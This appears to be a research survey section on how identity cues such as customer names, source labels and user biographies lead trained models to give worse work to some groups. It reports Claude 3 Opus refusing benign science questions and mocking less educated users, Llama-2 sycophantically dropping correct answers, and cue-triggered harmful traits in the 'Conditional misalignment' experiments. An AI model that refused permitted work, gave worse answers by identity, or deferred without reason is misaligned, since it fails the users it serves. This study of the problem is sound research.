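### How an identity cue differs from a brake light

The brake light comes on because the driver has just braked, but the customer's name is on the ticket before anyone starts work, and nothing the agent does can change it. The name is linked to skill because of how the firm assigned its staff.

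Model A fails because the light means something different once the model is driving. The ticket agent can fail Farrow without any such change, by copying the logs faithfully, so comparing its work with the logs would not reveal the problem.

The two cues also differ in what they cause. Switching on the brake light by hand would not make the driver brake. But changing "Farrow" to "Northgate" before the firm assigned a ticket would probably have sent it to a senior engineer, and the recorded work would have been different. The name affected the work only by affecting which engineer did it. Relying on the name therefore counts as causal confusion only if we take the engineer as given, and an experiment that changes the name gives different results depending on whether the same engineer does the work each time.

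In *Deploying Embodied Model with Online Residual Imitation*, Guo, Dong and colleagues (2026) describe a robotics problem that, like the problem with the name, more data can't solve. A small module learns to correct the actions of a robot's main model. If the module receives the main model's proposed action as input, it can cancel that action out exactly and learn the whole task from scratch. This solves the training problem perfectly but makes poor use of the main model, so they withheld that input. They also write that each known case of causal confusion has needed its own fix or expensive expert queries, and that nobody has shown that a fix for one case works on another.

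The closest parallel in robotics to a customer's name is probably the camera angle, which is also fixed in advance and reveals which set of demonstrations the present case resembles. Xing, Luo and colleagues (2025), in *Shortcut Learning in Generalist Robot Policies*, trained a robot arm on two sets of demonstrations, each with its own camera angle and its own instruction. When they gave the second instruction from the first angle, the robot carried out the first instruction. It succeeded in only 20% of these mismatched tests. After they added demonstrations with a third object, filmed from both angles, it succeeded in 75% and the shortcut disappeared. But in a simulation that gave each task its own camera angle, increasing the variety from two angles to ten reduced success to zero.

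The software firm could do the equivalent by giving some of Farrow's tickets to seniors and some of Northgate's to trainees. If it had assigned half of all tickets by coin toss, seniors would have handled 70% of Northgate's and 30% of Farrow's. By the mixture formula, the gap would fall from 32 points to 16, but it would not vanish as the robot's shortcut did. The robot could ignore the camera angle because the instruction already determined what to do. Nothing else on the ticket shows who would have done the work, so the name still helps with prediction until the assignment is fully even.

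### Which cures carry over

The table shows several fixes applied to the ticket example, assuming that the agent copies its training data perfectly and samples its answers, that the customers send equal numbers of tickets, and that no other cue reveals which customer sent a ticket.

| What the developer does | Northgate | Farrow | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 86% | 54% | 70% |
| Hides the customer's name | 70% | 70% | 70% |
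| Replaces every name with "Northgate" | 86% | 86% | 86% |
| Retrains on answers from the usual staff | 86% | 54% | 70% |
| Retrains on answers from randomly chosen staff | 70% | 70% | 70% |
| Retrains on answers from seniors only | 90% | 90% | 90% |

Hiding the brake light produced a better driver, but hiding the name only closes the gap between Northgate and Farrow. Service gets worse for Northgate by as much as it improves for Farrow, because the agent still imitates the trainees half the time. Real tickets also contain other identity cues. De Haan and colleagues found that their method worked less well when they scrambled the inputs so that each one mixed useful and misleading information, as most sentences in a ticket probably do.

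An automatic search might never hide the name. The average is 70% with or without it, so a search that compares total reward would not favor either version. The developer would have to compare results for each customer separately.

In *Scalable Causal Imitation Learning*, Tagor, Li and Bareinboim (2026) use a diagram of what causes what to choose the imitator's inputs. In one of their simulated tasks, wind disturbs both a robot's compass and its progress through a maze, and the diagram shows that the imitator should ignore the compass. Their methods reached about 90% of the expert's success rate on average, while methods that ignored causes reached almost none. A firm knows how it assigns tickets, so it could draw such a diagram. But the rule for choosing inputs excludes those that create a false link between actions and outcomes. The name is linked to the outcome only through the engineer's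 actions, so it would remain an input under this rule.

*Initial State Interventions for Deconfounded Imitation Learning* (Pfrommer, Bai and colleagues, 2023) presents a method that starts each demonstration from a random state. It finds which features of that state are related to the expert's actions, then hides any input that is unrelated to all of those features. The method doesn't require a diagram or an expert to question. In two simulated control tasks, it did much better than plain imitation and came close to the results of covering the misleading signal by hand. For tickets, a random start would mean pairing customers with bugs at random. The method would then hide the customer's name if the researchers described the starting state by the bug and the code alone. If they also included the customer's contract, the method would keep the name, because the contract affects who does the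 work.

Human teachers can also point out what matters, as in *CIVIL* (Dai, Ramirez Sanchez and colleagues, 2025), where they put physical markers on the relevant objects and describe in words what they are attending to. Seniors and trainees would both be unlikely to mark the customer's name, so this method could help hide the name from the agent, but the agent would still copy the trainees' habits.

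**Correcting for hidden facts.** Vuorio and colleagues' method leaves the gap almost unchanged if the hidden fact is the demonstrator's skill. A command has the same result whoever types it, so the agent can't learn about skill from the environment's responses and keeps the expectation it formed from the name at the start. In the earlier 20-step example, the agent would succeed 70% of the time for group A and 42% for group B, compared with 73% and 45% in the records. The method does stop the agent from treating its own mistakes as signs of a novice. Shao and colleagues' method doesn't fit either, because a demonstrator's skill lasts for the whole trace instead of fading as a disturbance does.

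Replacing "Farrow" with "Northgate" works better than hiding the name, because the agent then imitates mostly seniors, whoever is asking. This is the most direct way to intervene on the cue, but it could go wrong if the agent also associates the name with facts about Northgate's systems.

The result of asking experts depends on who answers. If seniors answer for every customer, the gap closes and both customers get senior work. If the firm sends questions about Farrow's tickets to the people who usually handle them, the agent learns the same gap again. The search for relevant inputs would also backfire by selecting the customer's name, which is among the best predictors of these answers.

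Often nobody knows which expert to trust. *Selective Sampling and Imitation Learning via Online Regression* (2023) treats experts' suggestions as noisy, and its guarantee measures the learner against a policy based on the experts, which may not be the best possible policy. *Policy Improvement via Imitation of Multiple Oracles* (2020) proposes using whichever expert is best in each situation, and gives an example in which switching between two equally flawed experts produces ideal behaviour. Similarly, a trainee who knows one database well might be the right person to ask about its bugs. But *Blending Imitation and Reinforcement Learning for Robust Policy Improvement* (2023) points out that choosing experts this way requires knowing how well each would do from each situation, which is usually unknown. To estimate that, the firm would need records of results, such as whether a bug came back.

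Even a good expert may give worse answers if the agent asks for help after making mistakes partway through a task. In *Recovering Reliable Supervision via Critique-Guided On-Policy Distillation* (2026), a teacher model's share of correct solutions fell from 82% to 29% as it continued from longer stretches of a student's mistaken work. If an agent starts badly more often on Farrow's tickets, the same expert could therefore give it worse help on them.

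## Experiments that train models on labelled experts and novices

The mixture formula predicts that a model will use any clue to who did the work if the clue helps it match the records. The most direct test is to supply such a clue by labelling each trace with its source, train a model on the traces, and then change or omit the label. Researchers have done this with routes through a grid, chatbot conversations, chess games and web pages. Most of them were trying to build a better model and discovered its dependence on the label incidentally.

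### An expert and a novice on a grid

The experiment by Yu and colleagues is the easiest to interpret. The task is to get from one cell to another on one of ten grids of 20 by 20 cells, each with up to four rectangular penalty zones. Reaching the goal earns 100 points. Each cell on the way subtracts 1 point, or 20 if it is in a penalty zone. The simulated expert always takes the best route. The novice knows where the goal is but ignores the penalty zones, so it often goes straight through them.

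In most of the training data, the novice starts a route and the expert finishes it, taking over after the novice makes two moves in a row inside a costly zone. Yu and colleagues call these examples interaction traces. They resemble help forum threads in which an experienced programmer steps in to help a beginner. The remaining traces show the expert working alone.

The researchers trained a separate small model for each grid and data set, each on 100,000 traces. A trace consists of a start, a goal and then a list of cells and moves. The model never receives a map, so it has to learn where the costly zones are from the routes. The main test used pairs of starts and goals that had not appeared in training and for which the novice would have crossed a costly zone. A route counted as correct only if it matched the expert's exactly.

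Some versions of the data labelled the source of each trace, with an "expert" token before each expert-only route and a "novice" token before each interaction trace. If the expert took over partway, an "expert" token marked where this happened. The tokens meant nothing to the model beforehand, and only showed that the traces came from two kinds of traveller.

In one data set, 500 of the 100,000 traces (0.5%) were expert-only. Models trained on the labelled version found the best route about 30% of the time when the prompt included the expert label. Models trained without labels almost never found it, and adding the label to their prompts made no difference. Their success rate rose only in proportion to the share of expert-only traces in the data.

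The labelled models failed entirely when the prompt had no label. This is worse than the mixture formula predicts, because a model with no information about who is acting should fall back on the overall mix of experts and novices. The models probably failed because a label always followed the goal in training, so a prompt without one was unlike anything in their training data. Yu and colleagues then hid each label with a fixed probability during training. The resulting models no longer failed entirely without a label, and when they had one, their success rate still exceeded the experts' share of the data. But without a label their success rate only matched that share, and when the share is 0.5%, a user who omits the label still gets almost no expert work.

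In Yu and colleagues' experiment, the success of models trained without labels rose in a straight line as the experts' share of the data grew. The voting argument doesn't explain this. Because the researchers always took the model's most likely next token, it should have followed the more common source nearly every time, and success should have jumped once experts produced most of the data. Perhaps each model relied on the few training routes that most resembled the one it had to find, and whether experts or novices had produced most of those routes varied from one test to the next.

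Yu and colleagues also trained models on data in which routes by an unaided novice replaced the interaction traces, and kept the labels. These models did worse when experts had produced 5% of the data or less. At 0.5%, they did worse even after the researchers cut the interaction data to the same total length as the novice's routes, so the models trained on interaction data must have learned something useful from the expert's rescues. In company logs, a senior employee who takes over a trainee's ticket leaves a similar record, and a routine note such as "escalated" could then act as an unintended source label.

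The labels on the grid were sometimes missing but never wrong. A customer's name is on every ticket, but it can mislead as a label of skill because trainees handle a tenth of Northgate's tickets. Yu and colleagues did not test labels that were sometimes wrong.

### OpenChat and its two templates

An older experiment found a similar dependence in a chatbot. In *OpenChat*, Wang, Cheng and colleagues (2023) trained a model on about 70,000 conversations that people had shared online. About 6,000 came from GPT-4 and 64,000 from the weaker GPT-3.5. Each source had its own template, in which the speakers' names began with "GPT4" or "GPT3". The GPT-3.5 conversations counted for a tenth as much in training. In use, the model always received the GPT-4 template.

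The scores below are average win rates on three tests in which another AI model compared the chatbot's answers with an older chatbot's.

| How the model learned | Average win rate |
|---|---|
| Both templates, GPT-3.5 conversations count for less | 77.3% |
| Both templates, all conversations count equally | 74.0% |
| No separate templates, GPT-3.5 conversations count for less | 60.5% |
| Ordinary training on GPT-4 conversations only | 64.5% |
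| Ordinary training on all conversations | 52.7% |

Adding the GPT-3.5 conversations made the chatbot worse with ordinary training but better with labels. The templates also affected performance far more than the reduced weight did. When Wang and colleagues gave the finished model the GPT-3.5 template instead, it performed much worse.

Some of that drop may reflect style, since a win rate measures which answer a judge preferred. People may also have asked the two original chatbots different questions, in which case the templates marked differences in the questions as well as in quality. Still, the model could produce both better and worse answers, and a few characters in the prompt determined which it gave. Because the developers set the template, every user got the better version. A company that chose the template according to a customer's contract would directly create a gap in answer quality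 between groups of customers. The password-locked models of Greenblatt and colleagues are an extreme version of this design.

### Chess models that play at a chosen strength

Chess records come with a label that no researcher had to invent, because chess servers give every player a rating. *Human-aligned Chess with a Bit of Search* (2024) describes Allie, a model that reads both players' ratings before the moves of the game. A separate token for every rating would have left few games for each one. It would also have hidden the fact that a player rated 1500 is closer in skill to one rated 1505 than to one rated 2000. Allie instead learns two vectors, or lists of numbers, for weak and strong play, and blends them according to the rating k:

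e_k = γ × e_weak + (1 − γ) × e_strong, where γ = (3000 − k) / 2500

A rating of 500 gives the weak vector alone, 3000 gives the strong vector alone, and 1750 gives an equal mix of the two. The newer Maia-3 uses the same kind of blend on a scale from 0 to 5000, according to *Increasing Skill Level Recruits Deeper Attention Layers in a Frozen Chess Transformer* (2026). Whoever writes the input to these models can set the skill level anywhere on the line between the weak and strong vectors.

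A model's play can improve quite smoothly as the rating in its label rises. On the positions that Jiao and colleagues selected, Maia-2 found the best move 44% of the time for ratings from 1200 to 1399, 62% for 1400 to 1599 and 78% for 1600 to 1799.

A player's own rating describes the demonstrator, so these models are doing what their developers intended. But Allie and Maia-2 also receive the opponent's rating. Servers usually pair players of similar strength, so the opponent's rating is a clue to the player's skill, much as Farrow's name is a clue to the engineer's skill. The mixture formula implies that a model that saw only the opponent's rating would play worse when the opponent is weak. Jiao and colleagues always set the two ratings to the same value, so their results can't show whether this happens.

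### Outperforming the demonstrators without labels

Zhang and colleagues trained chess models on the moves and results of human games, without the players' ratings. They trained each model only on games by players below a certain rating. At low temperature, the models capped at 1000 and 1300 both reached about 1500, but the model capped at 1500 did not surpass the players it learned from.

Zhang and colleagues attribute the difference to the variety of the players' moves. In common positions, each with more than 100 recorded moves, they found that players' choices varied less as the rating cap rose. They suggest that a player rated 1000 may be like a 1500 player who makes scattered mistakes, but that more than such mistakes separates a 1500 player from a 2000 player. A vote can remove scattered mistakes but can't supply knowledge that most of the voters lack.

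Most of the improvement came from a small number of positions. For the model capped at a rating of 1000, lowering the temperature raised the estimated chance of winning by about 2 percentage points on average, and by more than 5 in some positions. The share of moves that matched a chess engine's first choice rose from 23% to 30%. The model had no ratings to separate the players, so it in effect took a single vote across strong and weak players, whereas customers' names would divide that vote into separate groups.

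Abreu and colleagues describe three ways a model can outperform the demonstrators it learned from. These are denoising, which is their term for voting; selection, which gives more weight to demonstrators with expertise in the topic; and generalisation, which combines facts that no single demonstrator had put together.

They tested selection with simulated sources that each knew only 1% or 10% of a large set of invented facts, divided into 5,000 topics. If a source was right about a topic with probability s, it wrote about each fact in that topic with probability

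αs + (1 − α)

where α sets how far sources keep to what they know. At α = 1, a source that is right 90% of the time writes about a topic nine times as often as one that is right 10% of the time. At α = 0.8, it writes only about 3.3 times as often. The trained model became more accurate as α rose, and came close to perfect when there were enough sources.

The text in this experiment had no source labels. But sources wrote more often about what they knew, so a model could do well by learning the most common version of each fact, without working out who knew what. The result is therefore weak evidence that models identify demonstrators without labels.

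In the generalisation experiment, each source knew a single topic, and the test questions joined facts from two topics. The model answered 34% of them correctly, compared with 20% for simple guessing rules. It answered over 60% correctly when it wrote out the intermediate fact first, because this split the question into two parts, each of which some source could have answered. An agent that combined its training in this way could apply a debugging procedure from Northgate's tickets to Farrow's. But the experiment included no name or label that might have kept knowledge of the two topics separate.

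### Web addresses as labels

Web pages also come with a label, the address of the site. Gao, Wettig and colleagues (2025), in *Metadata Conditioning Accelerates Language Model Pre-training*, put this address in front of each page during pretraining, the first stage of training, when a language model learns from general text. They trained the model to predict the page but not the address.

The method works if the model also sees some pages without their web addresses. Gao and colleagues trained a 1.6-billion-parameter model on pages with addresses for the first 90% of training and on plain pages for the rest. It averaged 56.7 on ten tests, compared with 55.7 after ordinary training. An ordinary model needed 50% more text to match it. A model that saw addresses throughout training averaged only 50.3 when the test questions came without them, and its score on one set of science questions fell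 from 42.7 to 28.8. Mixing the plain pages in throughout training gave an average of 56.4. As in the grid experiment, a modest amount of unlabelled data prevented the large drop in scores.

The label still had some influence. The model that finished on plain pages answered 54.7% of common-sense questions correctly when the prompt had no address. It answered 60.9% correctly when the prompt included the address of a trivia site, and 53.6% when it included the address of 4chan, a message board notorious for offensive posts. Neither address changes which answers are right. With 1,000 questions, the one-point drop for 4chan could be chance, but the seven-point difference between the two sites is probably real.

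When Gao and colleagues replaced each address with a random string, the average score was again 56.7, so the model benefited just from knowing which pages came from the same place. Consistent substitutes for workers' names, like those in Ooak's data, would likewise group traces by worker.

The evidence is less clear on which other labels help. *URLs Help, Topics Guide* (2025) also found that web addresses sped up training: a model trained with them on 60 billion tokens (words or parts of words) matched one trained without them on 100 billion. But labels that gave a quality score, or a broad topic and format, made no noticeable difference. Gao and colleagues got nearly the full benefit from topic labels, though theirs were more specific, such as "technology leader biography". If labels help mainly by separating good text from bad, it is surprising that quality scores didn't help. Perhaps the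 model could already infer quality from the text itself.

*When Does Metadata Conditioning (NOT) Work for Language Model Pre-Training?* (Higuchi, Nishikawa and colleagues, 2025) used artificial languages to examine the harm that labels can do. Each text followed one of 32 grammars, set by five choices, each between two rules. Labels revealed none, one, three or all five of these choices, and appeared on only half of the training texts. At test time, the models received the beginning of a text without a label and had to finish it grammatically. The table shows how often they succeeded.

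| Choices revealed by the labels | First 5 symbols given | First 10 | First 25 | First 50 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 81% | 83% | 82% | 83% |
| One | 80% | 82% | 88% | 86% |
| Three | 7% | 88% | 88% | 86% |
| All five | 0% | 74% | 83% | 82% |

Higuchi and colleagues explain the pattern by splitting the prediction in two. Let x be the beginning of the text, y the rest and j the label:

P(y | x) = Σ_j P(j | x) × P(y | x, j)

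Labels make the model worse at working out a text's grammar for itself (the first factor), but they make it easier to learn how the text continues once the grammar is known (the second). A long beginning makes up for the first effect because it reveals the grammar.

In this experiment, leaving half of the texts unlabelled did not prevent the collapse. The grid models could fall back on the most common behaviour when they had no label, but a text that begins in one grammar has to continue in the same one. The average prediction loss was nearly identical for all four models, even when compared position by position in the text. A developer who monitored only the loss would not have noticed that two of the models failed on short prompts.

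### When the cue changes conduct

Mixed training data can also teach a model to show a bad trait when a cue appears. Experiments have shown this in language models for conduct, such as giving dangerous advice, but not for skill. They are still relevant because they show that a model can learn to respond to a cue that ordinary tests don't contain.

Dubiński, Betley and colleagues (2026), in *Conditional misalignment*, trained GPT-4o on recipes, a fifth of which were fish dishes with a poisonous ingredient. The rest were harmless dishes without fish. The trained model gave no harmful or hostile answers to a standard set of questions, but it gave some when the researchers put the questions in a nautical setting. For example, 8.7% of its replies to someone bored on a fishing trip were harmful or hostile. In another experiment, the researchers mixed code containing security flaws with ordinary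 helpful conversations. Even when 90% of the data was flawed code, under 0.4% of answers to the standard questions were harmful or hostile. The figure rose to 25% when the instructions asked for the answer in a Python template like those in the flawed code.

In *Homeopathic Learning*, Clarke, Dubiński and colleagues (2026) used the user's name as the cue, which is much closer to the cue in the ticket example. They told a teacher model to answer only in German and had it continue lists of numbers for a user called Michael. The lists contained no German. A student model trained on 5,000 of them never answered in German. The researchers then added 100,000 lists that the same teacher had written for other users without the German instruction. A student trained on the combined set answered Michael in German 72% of the time and everyone else in English. When they removed the names from all the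 examples, the effect vanished.

Clarke and colleagues suggest that the added lists provide a contrast. If every example involves both number lists and Michael, the student can't tell which of them the trait goes with, and it tends to attribute the trait to the lists. Ordinary lists for other users rule that out, which leaves the name. They express this in a simple statistical model, where L is the share of the trait that the student shows when it sees the name:

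L = 1 / (1 + c/n_p + c/(a + q × n_c))

Here n_p is the number of examples from the German-speaking teacher, n_c is the number of added examples and q is the similarity between the two kinds, from 0 to 1. The constants a and c represent the student's resistance to change. With the paper's illustrative values of 50 and 1,500, the formula gives 3% for the 5,000 German-teacher examples alone. Adding 100,000 closely matching examples raises this to 76%, but adding unrelated ones leaves it at 3%. In the experiment, general instruction data likewise had no effect when it replaced the matching lists.

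Company logs already contain this kind of contrast, because Northgate and Farrow send similar tickets. An auditor who read only Farrow's tickets would find mediocre work but no sign that the agent might connect it to Farrow's name. Clarke and colleagues raise a similar concern about training one model on the outputs of several specialised models. A flaw in one of the specialised models could become tied to that model's subject, and tests on other subjects would miss it.

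How far these results carry over to skill is uncertain. The students were small models, and the researchers constructed the data. The German-speaking student also picked up a habit that its training examples never showed, whereas the ticket agent would be copying poor work that appears in its training examples. That could make a gap in skill easier to learn, but neither paper tests this.

### Labels that nobody added

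The experiments on skill show that a model can learn to do better or worse work depending on a label. They can't show how often this happens by accident, because the researchers made the labels prominent and, in most cases, completely reliable. A customer's name in a company log is a less reliable guide to the quality of the work, and the ticket contains other details that the model could learn from instead.

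Gao and colleagues also trained an ordinary model for comparison, using the same kind of pages without addresses in front. Its results hint at what happens without deliberate labelling. When the researchers added a suitable made-up address to each test, such as a quiz site's for factual questions, this model's average score rose by only 0.1 points, compared with 0.5 for the model trained with addresses. Adding Wikipedia's address made its writing less toxic, so it had learned some associations with sources, but they hardly affected its test scores. This is weak evidence about company logs, because web pages rarely open with their own address, while a support ticket nearly always names the customer.

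The number of examples probably also matters. Clarke and colleagues trained a student model on data that included 100,000 ordinary lists, and it needed about 500 of Michael's lists before it began to answer him in German. If skill follows a similar pattern, an agent is more likely to learn to work better for one large group than another, such as paying users over free ones, than to learn to treat a customer with a dozen tickets differently.

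None of the experiments on skill included a requester. A closer test would be to train one agent on real tickets with the customers' names intact and another on the same tickets with the names shuffled, then give both agents the same bugs under each name. If only the first agent did worse work for Farrow, the likely cause would be the link between names and quality of work in the logs. Repeating the test on logs from many firms would begin to show how common such gaps are.

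## Tests of deployed models that change only the description of the user

Anyone who can send questions to a commercial model can ask the same question on behalf of different people, even though outsiders can't retrain the model on logs with the customers' names shuffled. In a **paired test**, researchers give the model the same task several times, changing only the identity cue, and compare the results item by item. They have used such tests on science questions, health advice and code. Some found large gaps and others found none. In a few cases, the user who seemed better educated got the worse answer.

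### Users who seem uneducated

In the earliest of these tests, Perez and colleagues (2022) put a short biography of a "very educated" or "very uneducated" user before questions from TruthfulQA, a benchmark about common misconceptions. The models endorsed more misconceptions for the uneducated user. Poole-Dayan, Roy and Kabbara (2024) point out in *LLM Targeted Underperformance Disproportionately Impacts Vulnerable Users* that this test used a single set of questions and no publicly available model. It also lacked a baseline without a biography, so a reader can't tell whether the uneducated user got worse answers than usual or the educated user got better ones.

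Poole-Dayan and colleagues ran a fuller version on GPT-4, Claude 3 Opus and the much smaller Llama 3 8B. Each model answered 817 multiple-choice questions from TruthfulQA and 1,000 from SciQ, a set of science exam questions, with and without a biography of the user. The less educated users included Jimmy, who is from a small town in Texas, fixes old cars and says he "didn't get much schoolin'", and Alexei, who is from a Russian village and writes in broken English. The educated users were a neuroscientist from Boston and an astrophysicist from Mumbai whose English is also imperfect.

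On TruthfulQA, all three models did significantly worse for the less educated users than with no biography. On SciQ, only Claude did clearly worse for both less educated users, and GPT-4's drop was small enough to be due to chance.

Jimmy and the neuroscientist differ in much more than schooling, so the researchers also wrote pairs of biographies with the same hobbies and very similar wording, in which only the level of education changed. The table shows the share of SciQ questions each model answered correctly.

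| Description of the user | GPT-4 | Llama 3 8B | Claude 3 Opus |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 96.2% | 88.7% | 95.6% |
| American, highly educated | 95.4% | 67.4% | 94.1% |
| American, less educated | 96.2% | 74.3% | 91.7% |
| Iranian, highly educated | 96.0% | 77.0% | 94.8% |
| Iranian, less educated | 95.4% | 66.0% | 69.3% |

Changing the Iranian user's education lowered Claude's score by more than 25 points, while the same change for the American lowered it by 2.4 points. GPT-4's score hardly changed with any of the biographies. Llama scored much lower with every biography than with none, and lower for the highly educated American than for the less educated one. Its drop from the baseline therefore looks like a general difficulty with biographies, and only a comparison between two described users can show a gap between groups. On TruthfulQA, however, Llama scored higher with each of the four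 biographies than with none.

The exact wording of a biography also matters. With a separate set of biographies, Claude answered about 80% of SciQ questions correctly for less educated Iranians, compared with 69% here. GPT-4 scored two to three points lower for less educated users from all three countries in that set, but showed no such drop with the matched pairs.

Claude lost some of its points by refusing to answer. It refused 10.9% of questions from less educated foreign users and 3.6% with no biography. The rate stayed between 3% and 4% for less educated Americans and for educated foreigners, so it rose only for users with both traits. GPT-4 and Llama didn't refuse more often for any of these users. One question was which type of bomb releases much more of its energy as heat than a conventional bomb does. With no biography, Claude correctly answered "nuclear". It told the less educated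 Russian that it wasn't comfortable discussing explosives, and suggested talking about fishing or folk music. Claude possessed the knowledge, in Greenblatt and colleagues' sense, but didn't show it to this user.

Poole-Dayan and colleagues also read Claude's refusals and found condescending or mocking language in 44% of those to less educated users and under 1% of those to educated ones. In some replies, Claude seemed to speak as the user. Asked about the amniotic egg, it explained that biology "wasn't exactly a priority subject for us country folk". Claude apparently sometimes took the user's biography as a description of the character it should play. To that extent, the test measured how well Claude thought the user would do on a science exam rather than how well it serves that user.

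The researchers acknowledge that people rarely begin a question with a biography of themselves, but they compare their set-up to ChatGPT's memory feature, which stores details about a user and applies them to later conversations. A language model wrote most of the biographies and may have exaggerated the stereotypes. The test also covered only a few countries, and all the questions were in English.

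### Repeats with other questions and newer models

*A Looming Replication Crisis in Evaluating Behavior in Language Models?* (Vaugrante, Niepert and Hagendorff, 2024) reports a failed attempt to repeat the Perez result. The researchers gave six models, including Claude 3 Opus and Llama 3 8B, 750 reasoning questions that they had checked by hand. Accuracy fell by about 1% on average with either biography and was 0.1% higher for the "very uneducated" user than for the "very educated" one.

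This doesn't necessarily contradict the earlier result. With 750 questions, two scores from the same model can differ by about four points by chance. The test could easily have missed a drop like the 2.4 points that Claude lost for the less educated American, though it would have detected one of 25 points. The questions were different too. TruthfulQA gives a model the chance to agree with a misconception that the user probably holds, and an arithmetic puzzle rarely does. But that can't be the whole explanation, because Claude's largest drop was on SciQ, which doesn't target misconceptions.

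These models are now more than two years old. In *Remembered as Brief*, Cahyono (2026) tested five newer ones, including GPT-6 Luna and Claude Haiku 5.5, on 100 everyday decisions. In one, a user with an attached garage asks where to put a generator to keep it out of the rain. A good answer has to mention carbon monoxide, even though the user didn't ask about it. The model received notes about the user in its memory, and two other models judged whether its answer left out anything critical. An omission counted only if both judges agreed.

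Schooling and language made little difference. One-line notes that the user spoke English as a second language or had left school at 15 raised the share of answers with a critical omission by at most 8 percentage points. This test measured omissions in free-form advice, while the earlier ones counted wrong answers to exam questions, so the results aren't directly comparable. Still, it suggests that a brief mention of low education no longer has the large effect it had on Claude 3 Opus, although part of the reason may be that one line is a weaker cue than a biography in broken English.

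Other notes had larger effects. When the memory described a user as anxious and bad with numbers, three of the five models left out critical information 7 to 12 percentage points more often than with irrelevant notes of the same length. The note "Prefers short, simple answers" raised the omission rate from 16% to 64% for Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite and from 4% to 14% for Claude Haiku 5.5. This note is a request, so a model should take it into account, but a short answer can still contain a warning. On the generator question, the same Gemini model included the safe distance in 23 words.

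The models also wrote notes of this kind themselves. Cahyono had a user mention in an unrelated chat, such as one about a dinner menu, that they got anxious and were hopeless with numbers and forms. The models recorded this in 78% to 100% of cases. Critical omissions were 3 to 14 points more common in their later answers on other subjects than in answers given with no such notes. But most of this increase may have come from having any earlier chat, because compared with the same chat without the remark, the increase was clear only for DeepSeek V4 Pro, at 8 points.

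Two other studies of memory found wider effects. *The Personalization Trap* (2025) gave 15 models tests of emotional understanding, with and without a user profile in memory. The profile changed the scores of 11 models, nearly always lowering them. In *Evaluating the Hidden Costs of Personalization in Large Language Models* (2026), a profile with no bearing on the question sharply lowered the judged quality of the answer, while memories retrieved from earlier conversations made almost no difference. A profile that lowers answer quality equally for everyone wouldn't create a gap between groups, as with Llama's SciQ scores, but a service that keeps profiles for only some of its customers could create one.

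### When the educated user gets the worse answer

A test of an older model, Llama-2-13b-chat, found the opposite of the Perez result. *Llama will abandon a correct answer if it thinks you're educated* describes conversations in which the model solves a grade-school arithmetic problem correctly and the user then insists on a wrong answer without giving a reason. The experimenter pushed the model's internal state towards "educated" or "uneducated" instead of including a description of the user. Earlier research had found that simple detectors can read the model's estimate of a user's education from that state.

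Across 1,000 problems, the model adopted the user's wrong answer 62% of the time without any push. Pushing it to treat the user as educated raised the rate to 97%, and pushing it to treat the user as uneducated lowered it to 39%. An equally strong push in a random direction did not change the rate, so the effect came from the user's apparent education and not from the push itself.

One commenter objected that this behaviour was sensible, because a coding assistant should give way more readily to a good programmer than to someone who has no idea what they're doing. The experimenter replied that the user had offered no argument, and that the model's replies were shortest when it gave way most often, which suggests that it wasn't rechecking the sum.

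The objection also prompted a test of the reverse case, in which the model's first answer is wrong and the user's correction is right. The model accepted the correction 86% of the time without a push, 99.5% of the time from an apparently educated user and 64% of the time from an apparently uneducated one. Who gets the better service therefore depends on how often the user is right. Suppose that the model keeps its own answer whenever it doesn't adopt the user's, and let r be the share of disagreements in which the user is right. The chance that the conversation ends with the correct answer is then

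Educated: 0.995r + 0.03(1 − r)

Uneducated: 0.64r + 0.61(1 − r)

The two are equal when r is about 0.62. If educated users are right less often than that when they disagree with the model, its deference harms them. On arithmetic, the model could avoid the trade-off by checking the sum, since the right answer doesn't depend on who is asking.

Newer models sometimes give self-described experts less information, though it is harder to say whether this leaves the experts worse off. In *Same Question, Different Answers*, Yousefi, Aiersilan and colleagues (2026) asked six models how to quit smoking on behalf of 12 people, from a 16-year-old student to a retired pharmacist. They counted how many of seven basic facts each answer contained, such as the existence of nicotine replacement therapy and the usual withdrawal symptoms. Five of the models gave experts fewer facts than novices, while GPT-5.5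 gave experts slightly more. The largest difference was for Claude Sonnet 4.6, which gave novices 4.2 facts on average and experts 2.7.

A retired pharmacist may not need to hear about withdrawal symptoms, so a shorter list isn't necessarily a worse answer. The count also relied on an automatic search for set phrases, which could miss facts that a more technical answer worded differently. The 12 people differed in several ways at once. The middle-aged novice was an office manager who had smoked a pack a day for 15 years, while the expert of the same age was a lung specialist who had kept his smoking secret. Yousefi and colleagues therefore describe their results as differences between scenarios, not as effects of expertise.

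The researchers found a larger difference by age. GPT-5.5 named prescription drugs for quitting in 22% of its answers to teenagers and 88% of its answers to middle-aged and retired users, and all six models showed the same pattern. But American regulators haven't approved these drugs for teenagers, so age affects the right answer and isn't an identity cue in the sense used here. The researchers then told the models to give everyone the same core facts and not to leave out drug names because a user seemed young. These instructions narrowed the difference by 25 to 62 points. It's less clear whether they improved the advice, since doctors wouldn't necessarily advise a teenager and an adult the same way.

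### Developers asking for code

Code allows a cleaner test, because whether a program passes its tests doesn't depend on who asked for it. In *When Who You Are Can Change the Code You Get*, Gupta, Figueiredo and colleagues (2026) gave two models 1,055 programming-contest problems. Each model attempted every problem once with no description of the user and once for each of 18 described developers. The descriptions combined three nationalities (Brazilian, Indian and Spanish), three genders (man, woman and non-binary) and two levels of experience (one year and seven years). The researchers collected more than 35,000 programs.

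Gemini 2.5 Pro solved 67.6% of the problems without a description of the user. It scored lower with each of the 18 descriptions, by 1.54 percentage points on average. The largest drop was 3.6 points, for a junior, non-binary Indian developer. The model failed 78 problems for this developer that it solved without a description, and solved 40 that it failed without one. Only this drop remained statistically significant after the researchers corrected for the number of comparisons.

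All 18 scores were lower than the baseline, but this could be due to chance, because the researchers compared them all with the same single run. If that run happened to score high, all 18 would look worse. Comparing the described developers with each other avoids this problem. Scores averaged 65.4% for the nine junior developers and 66.5% for the nine senior ones. This difference of about one point is small, but it is better supported than the overall drop.

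GPT-OSS-120B seemed to improve when given a description of the user. It solved 36.7% of the problems without one and 41.2% on average with one, and each of the 18 gains, from 3.4 to 5.7 points, was statistically significant. However, the model often ran out of space while reasoning and never finished its answer, and the researchers counted those problems as unsolved. This happened on 275 problems without a description and 203 on average with one. Of the problems it finished, it solved 49.6% without a description and about 51% with one. Much of the apparent gain may therefore come from the model finishing more often. The comparison isn't conclusive, because the two rates cover slightly different sets of problems and the extra ones it finished with a description were probably hard.

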